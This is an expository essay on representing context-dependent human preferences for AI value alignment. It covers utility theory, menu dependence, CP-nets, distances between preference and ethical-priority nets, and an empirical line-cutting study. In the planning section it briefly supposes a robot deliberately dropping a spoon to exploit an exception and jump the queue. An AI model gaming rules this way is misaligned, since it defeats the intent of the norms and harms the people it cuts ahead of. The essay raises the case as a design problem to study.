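# Representing context-dependent human preferences in AI planning and value alignment

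## What a preference formalism is and how context enters

A preference formalism is a precise notation for what someone prefers, together with rules for deriving further comparisons from those already stated. Economists, logicians and computer scientists all use them. They matter in AI because a machine that plans a trip or answers a request has to rank its options, and its users want it to rank them roughly as they would. Value alignment is the general problem of making an AI system act in accordance with the values of the people it serves or affects. It is hard partly because people's preferences, and especially their moral judgements, change with the situation.

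Waiting in line is an everyday example. Five people are queuing at a deli with a single cashier. A customer who is already eating his soup and drops his spoon can probably walk to the front for a new one. Someone who wants a glass of tap water can usually do the same, but someone who wants another soda can't, even though selling a soda might hold up the line no longer than filling a glass. A diabetic who walks in urgently needing sugar should presumably go first. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge these and similar cases in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*.

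It is hard to find a short rule that sorts the four cases. "Never cut" gives the wrong answer for the customer who dropped a spoon. "Cut only if you aren't buying anything" gives the right answer for the spoon, the water and the soda, but makes the diabetic wait at the back of the line. Time already spent in line doesn't separate the cases either, since the spoon, water and soda customers have all queued once and the diabetic hasn't. The dropped spoon and the low blood sugar are context, meaning features of the situation that change which option people prefer but that nobody is choosing.

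### Preference relations and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Formal work usually starts from the weaker comparison "x is at least as good as y", written x ≽ y, because the other comparisons can be defined from it. If x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x doesn't, the person strictly prefers x, written x ≻ y. If both hold, she is indifferent between them. If neither holds, x and y are incomparable for her. A preference relation is the full set of these comparisons over a fixed list of options.

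The theory relies mainly on two properties, completeness and transitivity. A relation is complete if any two options x and y can be compared, meaning that x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both). It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. The usual argument for transitivity is that someone who violates it can lose money. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with C, she will pay a little to swap C for B, B for A, and A for C, which leaves her with the option she started with and less money.

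Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in many everyday cases people neither have complete preferences nor need them. Incomparability is easy to confuse with indifference, but slightly improving one option can tell them apart. Suppose someone is torn between holding a friend's place in line, as she promised, and being fair to the strangers behind her. If the two options were equally good, shortening the strangers' wait by ten seconds would make fairness the better choice. Often she would still be torn, which means the options weren't equally good.

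A utility function assigns a number u(x) to each option so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Any complete and transitive relation over a finite list of options can be represented by a utility function, which we can construct by numbering the options upwards from the worst and giving ties the same number. Conversely, representing preferences as a single score assumes that they are complete and transitive, because any two numbers can be compared and ≥ is transitive.

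Such numbers show only how options are ranked. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theorem gives them more meaning by considering lotteries, which are options with uncertain results. It is the best known of the representation theorems, which prove that preferences meeting certain conditions behave as if they came from a numerical function. The conditions here are completeness and transitivity over all lotteries, continuity, and independence. Continuity means, roughly, that no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it can't be outweighed. Independence means that if someone prefers lottery L to lottery M, she also prefers a coin flip between L and N to a coin flip between M and N, whatever N is. If her preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique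 apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

Utilities can be derived from preferences between gambles and certain outcomes. For example, a customer might prefer immediate service to a ten-minute wait, and the wait to leaving hungry. Immediate service is assigned utility 1 and leaving hungry utility 0. She then compares the certain wait with a gamble that gives immediate service with probability p and otherwise sends her home hungry. If she is indifferent between them when p is 0.8, the wait has utility 0.8. Continuity guarantees that some p makes her indifferent, and independence allows the gamble with that p to replace the wait inside more complicated gambles.

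If a person's preferences meet the theorem's conditions, one number per outcome is enough to predict every risky choice they make. Someone who finds some options incomparable does not meet those conditions. The theorem also doesn't describe how people think; according to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, rational people merely act as if they maximise expected utility. Nor does it show that their preferences are moral. As the computer scientist Francesca Rossi writes in her lecture slides *Moral Preferences*, "Rationality does not imply morality". AI researchers still rely heavily on this framework. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which disputes that preferences are the right target for alignment, lists several major machine learning methods that assume human preferences fit a scalar reward or utility.

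A single utility function over the options "cut" and "wait" cannot represent the preferences in the queue example. The dropped spoon requires u(cut) > u(wait), and the soda requires the reverse. One could include the reason in the outcome and score "cut for a spoon", "wait for a spoon", "cut for a soda" and "wait for a soda". But completeness then requires ranking cutting for a spoon against waiting for a soda, a comparison nobody at the deli has to make. Rossi suggests a neater approach, in which an ethical theory is a function from a context to a partial order over actions (an order that may leave some pairs unranked). Each context gets its own ranking, so no comparison across contexts is necessary.

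### Four ways in which context enters

That definition is very general, and "context" covers at least four different things, which put different demands on a notation.

The simplest way to represent context is to attach a condition to a preference. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, mention a consumer who picks cold salad over hot soup in very warm weather and soup over salad in the cold. Neither preference is the default. A table with a row for each kind of weather fully represents these preferences, provided someone knows in advance that weather is what matters.

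Exceptions to a rule work differently, because the rule holds by default. People wait their turn unless there is a special reason not to. A customer who wants a soda should wait. If he is diabetic and the soda is his quickest source of sugar, he may go ahead. If he also has glucose tablets in his pocket, he should wait after all. Each new fact overturns the previous conclusion, whereas in classical logic adding premises never removes a conclusion. Logicians call rules that give way to recognised exceptions defeasible. If the exceptions were finite and known, one could rewrite them as conditions in a table, but usually nobody can list them all beforehand.

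Context can also come from the menu, the set of options on offer. Suppose the deli puts a jug of water by the door. Before, asking for tap water at the front was better than queuing for it. Now asking at the front looks rude, and queuing, though pointless, is at least fair to the others. Adding a third option has reversed the ranking of "cut" and "wait". An observer wouldn't see the reversal, because the customer now uses the jug.

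Earlier events matter too. Two travellers at the front of an airport security line both want to go through. One was in the line before and stepped out to use the bathroom, while the other has just arrived. Their claims to the place differ, but a formalism that compares only present states cannot represent this difference, because nothing morally relevant distinguishes the travellers' present situations.

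### The last apple

Of the four, menu dependence challenges the classical theory most directly. The economist Amartya Sen (1993) gave the standard example in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, in a passage that Bossert and Suzumura (2008) reproduce in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. A guest at a dinner table can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing. In Sen's words, she "decides to behave decently and picks nothing". If the basket had held two apples, she could reasonably have taken one.

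Let x be taking nothing, and let y and z be the two apples. The guest chooses x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}. Nobody would call her confused, but her choices break Chernoff's condition, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe as the weakest of the standard consistency conditions they consider. Under this condition, someone who picks x and rejects y from a set may not pick y after the set grows if x is still available. No utility function over the three options can fit the guest's choices either, because the first choice requires u(x) > u(y) and the second requires u(y) > u(x).

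The menu sometimes matters because it carries information. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recount an example from Luce and Raiffa, in which a restaurant customer orders fish rather than steak, hears that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and switches to steak. In his experience, only good restaurants serve frog's legs, and only good restaurants can cook a steak. His choices break Chernoff's condition too. But he cares about the quality of the steak, and we can state that preference without mentioning the menu. If a friend had vouched for the kitchen, the frog's legs would have made no difference. The guest's rule, by contrast, has to mention the basket, however much the guest knows about the apples. A machine's designer would therefore need a better model of the customer's beliefs in the restaurant case, and a way to write down a norm about menus in the apple case.

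### Redescribing the options

The standard reply to Sen is that the theorist described the options badly. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different acts. The guest dislikes the first and likes the second, so her choices are consistent once the options are relabelled. Many decision theorists would agree that an option's description should include whatever the chooser cares about. Relabelling also handles the other kinds of context, with options such as "cutting for a dropped spoon" and "going back to a place one had already reached".

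Bhattacharyya and colleagues formalize this reply. They pair each option with the menu it came from and add a relation that specifies when taking the same thing from two menus counts as the same act. For the guest, taking an apple from a basket of two is the same act as taking one from a basket of five, but taking a lone apple is a different act. Bossert and Suzumura get a similar result without relabelling the options. They write the norm as a list of forbidden pairs of menu and option, and require only that the chosen option be at least as good as everything the norm permits. In the guest's case the list has one entry, "the apple, from a basket with one apple", and an ordinary liking for apples then explains both choices.

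Either device can make any behaviour count as consistent if it is taken to the limit. If every difference between menus counts as a difference between acts, no act ever appears in two menus, and Chernoff's condition never applies because it compares choices across menus. If the list of forbidden pairs matches each menu with everything the person didn't choose from it, her choices fit a preference relation in which she is indifferent between all things. Bossert and Suzumura don't recommend arbitrary norms, but their framework places almost no limit on which norms go on the list.

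So someone has to decide which differences count, because the choices alone don't settle it. The guest may be avoiding the last piece of fruit in the basket, or the only fruit of its kind. The two rules agree when the basket holds one apple, but when it holds one apple and three pears, only the second rule stops the guest from taking the apple. Sen's main point was that one can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that redescription removes the formal inconsistency but doesn't refute this point, which seems right. A machine that learns only from behaviour has the same problem.

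### From one decision to a plan

So far, each example has involved one choice from one menu. A plan is a sequence of actions, so comparing plans means comparing whole courses of events. Two plans for a robot that fetches lunch may both end with soup and a spoon on its owner's desk, although in one the robot pushes past four people. A ranking of end states treats these plans as equal. The number of possible plans also grows quickly with their length. Ten possible actions at each of ten steps give ten billion sequences, far too many to rank by hand.

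Hansson (1996), in *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference*, showed that a preference relation can guide a single choice under much weaker conditions than completeness and transitivity. The stronger conditions follow if the same relation must also guide choice after some of the options drop out. Planners often lose options, for example when the soup sells out or the cashier goes on break, and knowing only the original favourite then doesn't help them choose another.

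Planning also makes context harder to separate from choice. The spoon on the floor was context because nobody chose to drop it. But if a robot wants to reach the front and knows it may go there after dropping a spoon, it has a reason to drop one. People would immediately recognize this as a ploy. A machine can do so only if the formalism represents how the exception came about.

### What value alignment requires of a formalism

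To be useful in alignment, a notation for human preferences must serve four purposes that are in tension with each other.

A preference formalism has to express the preferences people have, including their conditions and exceptions and how they depend on the available options and past events. It also has to leave options unranked where people do. A separate ranking for every possible situation would express all of this, but it would be useless for almost any other purpose.

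Someone must also be able to fill in the formalism, either by asking people about their preferences (elicitation) or by learning from their behavior. Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 possible outcomes and about 550 billion pairs to compare. If preferences are complete and transitive, a questioner can infer most of the answers from earlier ones, but a full ranking still takes nearly twenty million questions in the worst case. Rossi calls preference elicitation very difficult and thinks a moral ordering is even more elusive.

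The machine also has to use the description of preferences to find the best available option, and to check whether one option is preferred to another, in a reasonable time. Compactness alone doesn't ensure this, since a short description can imply an enormous ranking that is slow to search.

Finally, the formalism has to extend to cases that nobody described. The rule "no cutting" is easy to state and compute, and it covers every queue, but it gives the wrong answer for the dropped spoon. Awad and colleagues expect hand-written rules to fail when they are too general for an unusual case, and systems trained on examples to fail when an exception looks very different from the training data. In one of their scenarios, a person at the back of a bathroom line is about to throw up. A table of verdicts about deli lines doesn't include this case, but the people ahead in line can judge it without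 a table.

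## CP-nets and the comparison of preferences with ethical priorities

People can rarely rank every possible situation, but they can often say which features matter to a particular choice. Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, use that knowledge to replace a single ranking of all situations with a small table for each feature. They date from 1999. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) counts them among the most popular languages for describing preferences compactly.

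A CP-net's tables contain "all else equal" statements, which philosophers call ceteris paribus preferences. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2004) uses an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant that a round table is better if the height, wood, finish and price are about the same, not that any round table is better than any square one. Most everyday preferences seem to be like this.

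### Variables, tables and flips

A CP-net has variables X₁, …, Xₙ, each with a finite list of values. For each variable, the person names its parents, which are the other variables that can change her preference over its values. An arrow runs from each parent to the variable. Each variable also has a conditional preference table, which ranks its values for every combination of its parents' values. An outcome assigns a value to every variable.

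Suppose a row in a variable's preference table ranks x above x′ when the variable's parents have the values u. Then any outcome with u and x is better than the otherwise identical outcome with x′. A worsening flip changes exactly one variable to a value that its table ranks lower, given the values of its parents. One outcome dominates another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second. If no such chain connects two outcomes in either direction, they are incomparable.

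If the net is acyclic, meaning its arrows never form a loop, Boutilier and colleagues prove that at least one complete ranking agrees with all the tables. Sorting the outcomes by a variable that has no parents, then within each of its values by the next variable, and so on down the arrows, produces such a ranking. Usually several rankings agree with the tables. Outcome o dominates o′ if o ranks higher in all of them.

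### John in the queue

John is first in line, and someone asks to go ahead of him. At airport security he always refuses, for security reasons. Elsewhere, when John is on time he lets the person go ahead, and when he is late he refuses. He would rather be on time than late, all else equal.

This gives three variables: the place, the time and John's answer. The table for time has a single row, with "on time" above "late". Place has no table, because John hasn't expressed a preference between places. His answer has both other variables as parents:

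| Place | Time | John's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | On time | refuse ≻ let in |
| Airport | Late | refuse ≻ let in |
| Elsewhere | On time | let in ≻ refuse |
| Elsewhere | Late | refuse ≻ let in |

There are eight outcomes, four for each place. At the airport, the best outcome is that he is on time and refuses. One worsening flip changes his answer, so he is on time but lets the person in. Another makes him late, but he still refuses. From either of these, one more worsening flip leads to the worst airport outcome, in which he is late and lets the person in. The two middle outcomes are incomparable because they differ in both time and answer, and getting from one to the other takes one improving flip and one worsening flip.

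Elsewhere, the four outcomes form a chain:

on time, let in ≻ on time, refuse ≻ late, refuse ≻ late, let in.

The first step down uses the row for being on time, the next uses John's preference for punctuality, and the last uses the row for being late. No flip changes the place, so airport outcomes cannot be compared with outcomes elsewhere. This is a small version of Rossi's proposal that each context should have its own partial order.

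Recording John as indifferent between the two places would be a mistake. If he were indifferent, an on-time refusal at the airport would be as good as one elsewhere, all else equal, and the same would hold for letting someone in. But John prefers refusing to letting in at the airport, and prefers the reverse elsewhere. An on-time refusal at the airport would then be better than letting someone in at either place, which would be better than an on-time refusal elsewhere. Since the two refusals would be equally good, the refusal at the airport would be better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues give an abstract version of this contradiction. John's net therefore has to leave his preference about places unstated, which strictly speaking makes it what Goldsmith and colleagues call a generalized CP-net, one whose tables may have gaps.

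The chain also contains a priority that John may not have intended. He said he would rather be on time, all else equal, and "all else" includes his answer. If he refuses in both cases, he therefore prefers being on time, when refusing is wrong, to being late, when refusing is right. So outside the airport, being on time takes priority over answering correctly. At the airport, the right answer doesn't depend on the time, and being late and answering wrongly are incomparable.

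Boutilier and colleagues find it "somewhat surprising" that preferences about a parent feature take priority over preferences about its child. This may be harmless when choosing soup and wine, but it could be a serious problem in a moral CP-net. If the right act depends on a feature that the person also has a preference about, that preference can outrank the moral verdict without anyone having decided that it should.

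### How large the tables get

With twenty yes-or-no variables, each with at most two parents, a CP-net's tables need at most 80 rows, whereas a full ranking would have to order over a million outcomes. A row for a variable with two parents applies whatever values the other seventeen variables take, so it ranks 2¹⁷ = 131,072 pairs of outcomes. With n binary variables, a row for a variable with k parents ranks 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ pairs. Together, the tables directly rank about 10.5 million of the roughly 550 billion pairs. Chains of flips rank many of the others, and the rest are incomparable.

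However, each additional binary parent doubles the number of rows, so a variable with ten binary parents needs 1,024 rows. Ten is plausible for a queue, where the answer might depend on whether the person is ill, has dropped something, has already waited, wants to buy anything, is travelling with a child, and so on.

Goldsmith and colleagues shorten such tables by allowing any logical formula as the condition of a preference. If any of ten excuses is enough to let someone in, one rule with ten alternatives replaces 1,023 rows, and another rule covers the person with no excuse. However, the rules may contradict each other or leave a case uncovered. Checking that they do neither is coNP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Neither the table nor the formula can account for an eleventh excuse that nobody thought of, because it has no variable.

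### Finding the best outcome and comparing two

An algorithm can find the best outcome in an acyclic CP-net by going through the variables, parents before children, and giving each one the value ranked highest in its preference table for the values its parents already have. This takes time proportional to the number of variables. It also works when some values are already fixed, as long as they are held constant.

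Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses this procedure to display medical records. One example record has six components, including X-rays, a CT image and a physician's notes, and the physician's preferences about showing or hiding each component form a CP-net. When a reader opens or closes a component, the system treats the reader's recent choices as fixed and recomputes the best display of everything else.

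John's decision is even simpler because the place and time are settled before anyone asks him for a favour, so the sweep uses only one row of his table. The comparisons between being on time and being late don't affect his answer. SEP-nets, an extension of CP-nets, represent such background facts as separate variables.

Deciding whether one outcome dominates another is much harder. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete for general CP-nets, even when the net is free of contradictions. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, and researchers widely believe that the hardest of these problems take exponential time. According to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), dominance remains NP-hard even for nets whose arrows form no cycles, although some special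 cases are tractable.

Goldsmith and colleagues prove that comparing outcomes is hard by translating problems from STRIPS, a classic planning language, into CP-nets. An action in STRIPS has preconditions and effects. After some preparation, each action changes one fact, and its preconditions become the condition for preferring that fact's new value. An improving flip in the net then corresponds to an action, and a chain of flips corresponds to a plan. Deciding whether one outcome dominates another therefore means deciding whether a plan leads from one state to another, and the shortest plan may be very long.

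This matters for ethics because, in a moral dilemma, the best outcome is often unavailable and an agent must choose between two bad options. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, worry about cases where both options are catastrophic and the agent has little time. An agent using a CP-net can find the best outcome quickly but still be slow to determine which of two bad options is preferable. Even a fast answer might not help, since the two options may be incomparable.

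### What all-else-equal statements leave out

Two outcomes are most often incomparable because they involve a trade-off. If a₁ is better than a₂ and b₁ is better than b₂, and neither preference depends on the other variable, then a₁b₁ is best and a₂b₂ is worst, but the tables do not rank a₁b₂ against a₂b₁. John's two middle outcomes at the airport have this form. He may well have a view about whether arriving late is worse than letting someone through, but he cannot express it in a statement that holds everything else fixed.

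TCP-nets, in which the T stands for trade-offs, add statements about the relative importance of variables. John could say that time matters more than his answer. He would then prefer being on time and letting the person in to being late and refusing, and the airport half would become a chain too. Importance can be conditional, so time could matter more on ordinary days and the answer during a security alert. These statements are still qualitative, so they can't specify how many minutes of delay would be as bad as one bad answer.

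Probabilistic CP-nets, or PCP-nets, replace the single order in each row with a probability distribution over orders. For example, when John is on time and outside the airport, the probability that he prefers to let people in might be 0.8. Loreggia and colleagues suggest using such nets to represent uncertainty about what is moral, with learning as a gradual shift of probability towards a single order. The 0.8 could describe an observer's uncertainty about John, John's own doubts, or a population in which four out of five people would let the person in. A machine needs to respond differently in each case, since an observer who is unsure about John can ask him, but asking won't make a divided population agree.

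Some preferences don't fit an acyclic net. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and who also prefers meat when drinking red wine and fish when drinking white. She likes each of these two meals better than any she could get by changing only the wine or only the food. An acyclic net has only one best outcome, so it can't represent her preferences. A net in which wine and food are each a parent of the other represents them correctly.

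A CP-net with a loop may rank an outcome above itself, and testing whether it does is PSPACE-complete as well. Boutilier and colleagues defend the acyclic restriction because they found it hard to think of sensible preferences that needed a loop. They add that a designer can merge variables that depend on each other into one variable with more values, although this enlarges the tables. Their defence concerns preferences over things like documents and dinners, rather than ethical priorities. Loreggia and colleagues point out that if some orderings are impossible to represent, a CP-net may only approximate the true ethical ordering.

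### A second net for ethics

In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) asked whether a group's ethical principles could enter a decision like the preferences of one more "dummy" participant, or whether they needed different treatment. A year later, Loreggia and colleagues conjectured that preference formalisms could also represent ethical principles, since these too rank possible decisions by priority. CP-nets appealed to them because people's moral judgements depend on context and because their preference tables need no numbers. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) extends the approach to norms about what to do after breaking another norm.

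Loreggia and colleagues also drew on Sen, who had argued in 1974 that morality requires judging among preferences. He proposed doing this with a metaranking, a ranking of preference rankings. If one CP-net serves as the moral standard, other nets can be ranked by their distance from it, with smaller distances counting as morally better. This makes Sen's idea computable but considerably narrower, since two people with very different faults can be equally far from the standard and would then be ranked as morally equal.

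Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Francesca Rossi and Kristen Brent Venable turned the idea into a decision procedure in 2018. Rossi and Mattei (2019) describe the procedure in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*. One CP-net represents a person's preferences and another represents ethical priorities. The procedure measures the distance between the two nets and compares it with a threshold, which I will call the net threshold.

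If the distance between the person's preferences and the ethical priorities is below a threshold, the decision follows the person's preferences alone. If it is above the threshold, the procedure searches the person's preference ordering for a compromise that is close enough to the ethical decision. A separate decision threshold sets how close the compromise has to be.

Rossi and Loreggia (2019), in *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, give two reasons for keeping the preference and ethical-priority nets separate. Designers can choose how to combine them, and different parties can supply them. For example, John could provide his own preferences while the airport provides the priorities for its security line.

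### Measuring the distance

The distance between two CP-nets should depend on how they order outcomes, since nets that look alike can produce very different orderings. *CPMetric* (2018) makes this point and credits Loreggia and his co-authors with the first formal distance between CP-nets.

For complete rankings, the usual measure is Kendall's tau distance, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. Extending it to partial orders requires a penalty p for pairs that only one of them ranks. For two partial orders P and Q, the distance is the sum of K(i, j) over all pairs of outcomes i and j, where

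- K(i, j) = 0 if P and Q order the pair the same way, or both leave it unranked;
- K(i, j) = 1 if they order it in opposite ways;
- K(i, j) = p if one orders it and the other leaves it unranked.

The penalty p is at least ½ and less than 1. If p were below ½, going from an order to its reverse through "unranked" would be shorter than going directly, which would violate the triangle inequality. Keeping p below 1 makes leaving a pair unranked count as a smaller disagreement than ranking it the opposite way.

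Suppose John has a brother who always refuses to let anyone in but otherwise shares his preferences. Their nets differ only in the row for being on time outside the airport. This difference reverses one pair of outcomes. It also means that the brother's outcomes don't form a chain as John's do, because he has no ranking between letting someone in when on time and refusing when late. The distance is therefore 1 + p, or 1.5 if p is ½.

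One can do this by hand with eight outcomes. With twenty binary variables there are far too many pairs, and ranking even one of them may require a hard dominance test. The four researchers therefore use an approximation that is quick to compute. *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets* (2023), which deals with combining several people's nets, illustrates one possible shortcut. It counts only swaps, which are pairs of outcomes that differ in one variable. For each of the n variables, take all m parents it has in either net. Each combination of their values governs 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ swaps, so one can find the combinations on which the tables disagree and add up their swaps without listing the outcomes.

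For John and his brother, the swap count is 1, which misses the pair that John ranks only through a chain of flips. Loreggia and colleagues had criticised an earlier distance between CP-nets for the same omission. They also warned that a small change in a variable's preference table can reverse many pairs, depending on where the variable is in the graph. *CPMetric* instead trains a neural network to estimate the distance between the orderings directly from the compact nets.

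In experiments with the full procedure, Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable found that following the ethical priorities did not make decisions significantly worse by the person's own preferences. This suggests that people could accept such a system. It is weaker evidence that the system's decisions are ethical, because the experiments measure what the person gives up, and the ethical net is assumed to be correct.

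### Many small disagreements and one grave one

A distance of this kind counts disagreements without weighing them, which can give bad results. Suppose an ethical code for queues covers whether to let someone in and whether to greet them. The first decision depends on whether the person urgently needs sugar, whether they have already queued and whether they want to buy something, so there are eight possible contexts. The code favours a greeting in all of them.

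Ann agrees with the code except in one context, where she refuses the diabetic who has just walked in and needs to buy a soda. In all eight contexts, Ben agrees with the code about whom to let in but prefers not to greet anyone. Ann's disagreement reverses two swaps, one with a greeting and one without. Ben's reverses sixteen, because it applies in every context, whether or not he lets the person in. With p at ½, the extended Kendall distance from the code is 3 for Ann and 24 for Ben, which is the same 1 to 8 ratio.

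If the net threshold is 10, Ann may follow her own preferences and turn the diabetic away, while Ben's bad manners trigger the search for a compromise. Adding detail makes the problem worse, because ten facts about the person asking produce 1,024 contexts and put Ben 1,024 times as far from the code as Ann.

Ann would fail the net threshold if it were lowered to 2, but her decision could still pass the decision threshold. Suppose the decision threshold allows a difference of one feature from the decision the code ranks highest, which is to greet the diabetic and let him in. Ann prefers to greet him and refuse him entry. Her choice differs in one feature, so it passes as a compromise. Allowing no differences would force her to let him in, but it would also rule out every harmless departure from the code.

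Comparing the nets only in the context at hand would be an improvement, since Ann's agreement about other people would no longer offset her treatment of the diabetic. But Ann and Ben are both at distance 3 in that context, because nothing in the calculation makes leaving someone in danger count as worse than failing to say hello.

Soft constraints, which assign a degree of satisfaction or a penalty to combinations of values, can represent that information. Loreggia and colleagues discuss a fuzzy version in which an option gets the score of its worst component. If refusing the diabetic scores 0.1 and omitting a greeting scores 0.8, a rude person who lets him in scores much higher than a polite one who doesn't. They also discuss weighted constraints, which add up penalties and so resemble utilitarianism. Both versions require the kind of numbers that CP-nets were meant to avoid, and someone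 has to justify them. For grave wrongs, that seems worth doing. A designer who can't say whether the right score is 0.1 or 0.2 can still be sure that it should be far below 0.8.

### When people disagree about the priorities

The procedure also assumes a single ethical net to measure against. Rossi and Mattei ask who should decide its content, given that ethical views differ between cultures and change over time. If the people affected disagree, one response is to look for statements they could all accept.

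George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, define what such a set of statements would have to be like. Each stakeholder starts with a consistent set of preferences between alternatives. A middle ground must satisfy five conditions:

1. It is consistent, and it rules something out.
2. If all the stakeholders' statements are compatible, it is equivalent to all of them together.
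3. Each statement in it is compatible with every individual statement of every stakeholder.
4. Each statement in it follows from what at least one stakeholder said.
5. No stronger set of statements meets the other four conditions.

George and Ozaki take their example from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose which of two groups to save from a car accident. One participant would save one adult and four children rather than two adults, three children and three dogs. Another has the opposite preference. George and Ozaki suggest that both might accept the weaker statement that, without the dogs, saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children. The second participant could agree to this if they chose the other group because of the dogs.

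One approach assumes that people compare alternatives by an order of importance. In a lexicographic model, the most important feature decides, and the next one matters only if there is a tie. A hierarchical model can also combine features at one level, for instance by comparing the total number of humans first and then the number of children.

Under these assumptions a middle ground may not exist. The proof uses two abstract features, which in a queue could be urgent need and time already waited. One stakeholder holds that a person in need who hasn't waited has at least as good a claim as one who has, which in this model means that only need counts. The other holds that a person who has waited but isn't in need has at least as good a claim as one who has waited and is in need, so only waiting counts. The two stakeholders can't agree that a person in need should go before someone with neither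 need nor waiting time, because the second sees no difference between those two people.

There may also be several middle grounds, and any two that aren't equivalent contradict each other. George and Ozaki's proof of this shows a weakness in the third condition, which checks a proposed statement against each stakeholder's statements one at a time. Suppose one person ranks need above waiting and a quick request above a slow, prepaid order, and another person reverses both. The first person's views together imply that someone with a need and a quick request goes before someone who has waited and prepaid, while the second person's imply the opposite. Each conclusion is compatible with each of the four original statements taken singly, so either can belong to a middle ground, even though one stakeholder would reject it outright. Choosing between the middle grounds therefore brings back the original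 disagreement.

For lexicographic models, checking whether a middle ground exists is easy. George and Ozaki show that testing two simple statements per feature is enough, so ten features require twenty tests. But their method for constructing the whole middle ground takes exponential time. For hierarchical models, even checking whether a set of preferences is consistent is NP-complete.

They describe CP-nets as perhaps the most convincing earlier way to model preferences, but also as less tractable. Their own test is fast because it uses lexicographic models, which don't have the conditional tables of CP-nets. In a lexicographic model, each feature counts in the same direction in every context. Such a model therefore can't represent John's preferences outside the airport, where he prefers to let someone in when he is on time but prefers not to when he is late.

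## The line-cutting study and SEP-nets

John and his brother are invented, so their preference tables could contain anything. To find out when real people think someone may cut in line, Awad and colleagues ran an experiment in 2020 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They used the answers to build an SEP-net (Scenario-Evaluation-Preference network) and tested how well it predicted the participants' verdicts. The journal version appeared in 2024.

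### The experiment

Each participant imagined standing in line at a deli, outside a single-occupancy bathroom, or at airport security. In each of the 25 scenarios (twelve for the deli, seven for the bathroom and six for the airport), someone had a different reason for wanting to go to the front. Participants answered yes or no to a question such as whether it was OK to ask the cashier for a new spoon without waiting in line.

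Participants also answered seven evaluation questions about every scenario. In five, they rated how much better or worse off the line as a whole, the first person in line, someone in the middle, the last person and the person cutting would be because of the cutting. In another, they rated how people would fare if everyone in the same situation cut in line. The scale for these six questions ran from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off). In the seventh, they rated how likely the scenario was on any given day, from 0 to 100. Half of the participants gave all their verdicts first, and the other half answered the evaluation questions first.

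Awad and colleagues report that 407 people took part and that they kept the data of the 301 who passed an attention check. But their appendix lists the average verdict on each scenario for each question order, and only groups totaling at least 400 people could produce those averages. Either far fewer people failed the check than the paper reports, or the published averages include people who failed it.

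### Which excuses people accepted

Pooling the two question orders gives these shares of participants who found the cutting acceptable:

| Line | Reason for cutting and share who accepted it |
|---|---|
| Deli | diabetic who urgently needs sugar 89%; technician with questions about the oven 88%; used the last of the bathroom soap 88%; dropped spoon 85%; no toilet paper in the bathroom 81%; father of the family is already ordering 72%; spouse is already ordering 69%; tap water 56%; very hungry after a 24-hour fast 31%; questions about a catering order 31%; another soda 31%; a sandwich 21% |
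| Bathroom | about to throw up 86%; aid to an elderly person at the front 85%; forgotten jacket 80%; cleaner 78%; only washing hands 46%; friend of someone at the front 27%; needs the bathroom 25% |
| Airport | flight in 20 minutes 59%; has to leave the line for the bathroom 57%; loudly crying baby 56%; jacket left at check-in 50%; works at a café inside 45%; flight in three hours 19% |

These percentages reverse the averages in the appendix, where the spoon scores about 0.15 and the sandwich about 0.79. In the data, 1 must mean refusing the request, although the paper's text implies that it means accepting. If 1 meant accepting, being diabetic would be the worst excuse at the deli and simply wanting a sandwich would be the best.

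Most participants agreed about the spoon, the soda and the diabetic. They were more divided over the glass of tap water, with 44% saying they would send the customer to the back of the line.

Awad and colleagues also checked whether a slightly longer rule could explain the verdicts. They coded each scenario for whether the person wanted the main service of the line, such as buying food at the deli or using the toilet. The rule "cut only if you don't want the main service" matches about 56% of the individual verdicts, while calling every request acceptable would match 58%. The rule forbids the diabetic and the person about to throw up from cutting, and it allows the customer with questions about catering to cut, though most participants would refuse that customer.

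The researchers take the in-between percentages as a first hint that people don't follow a simple rule. The hint is weak because each person could only say yes or no, so the group percentages can't show whether individuals are weighing anything. The result would also be 56% if 56% of people firmly believed that free water justifies cutting and the rest firmly believed it doesn't.

### Fast rules and slow exceptions

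Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking that relies on simple rules (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Dual-process theories of morality usually hold that System 1 supplies rules such as "no stealing", while System 2 adds up good and bad consequences. For example, someone might use System 2 to work out that spending $5 on mosquito nets will help children in a crisis more than spending it on chocolate bars.

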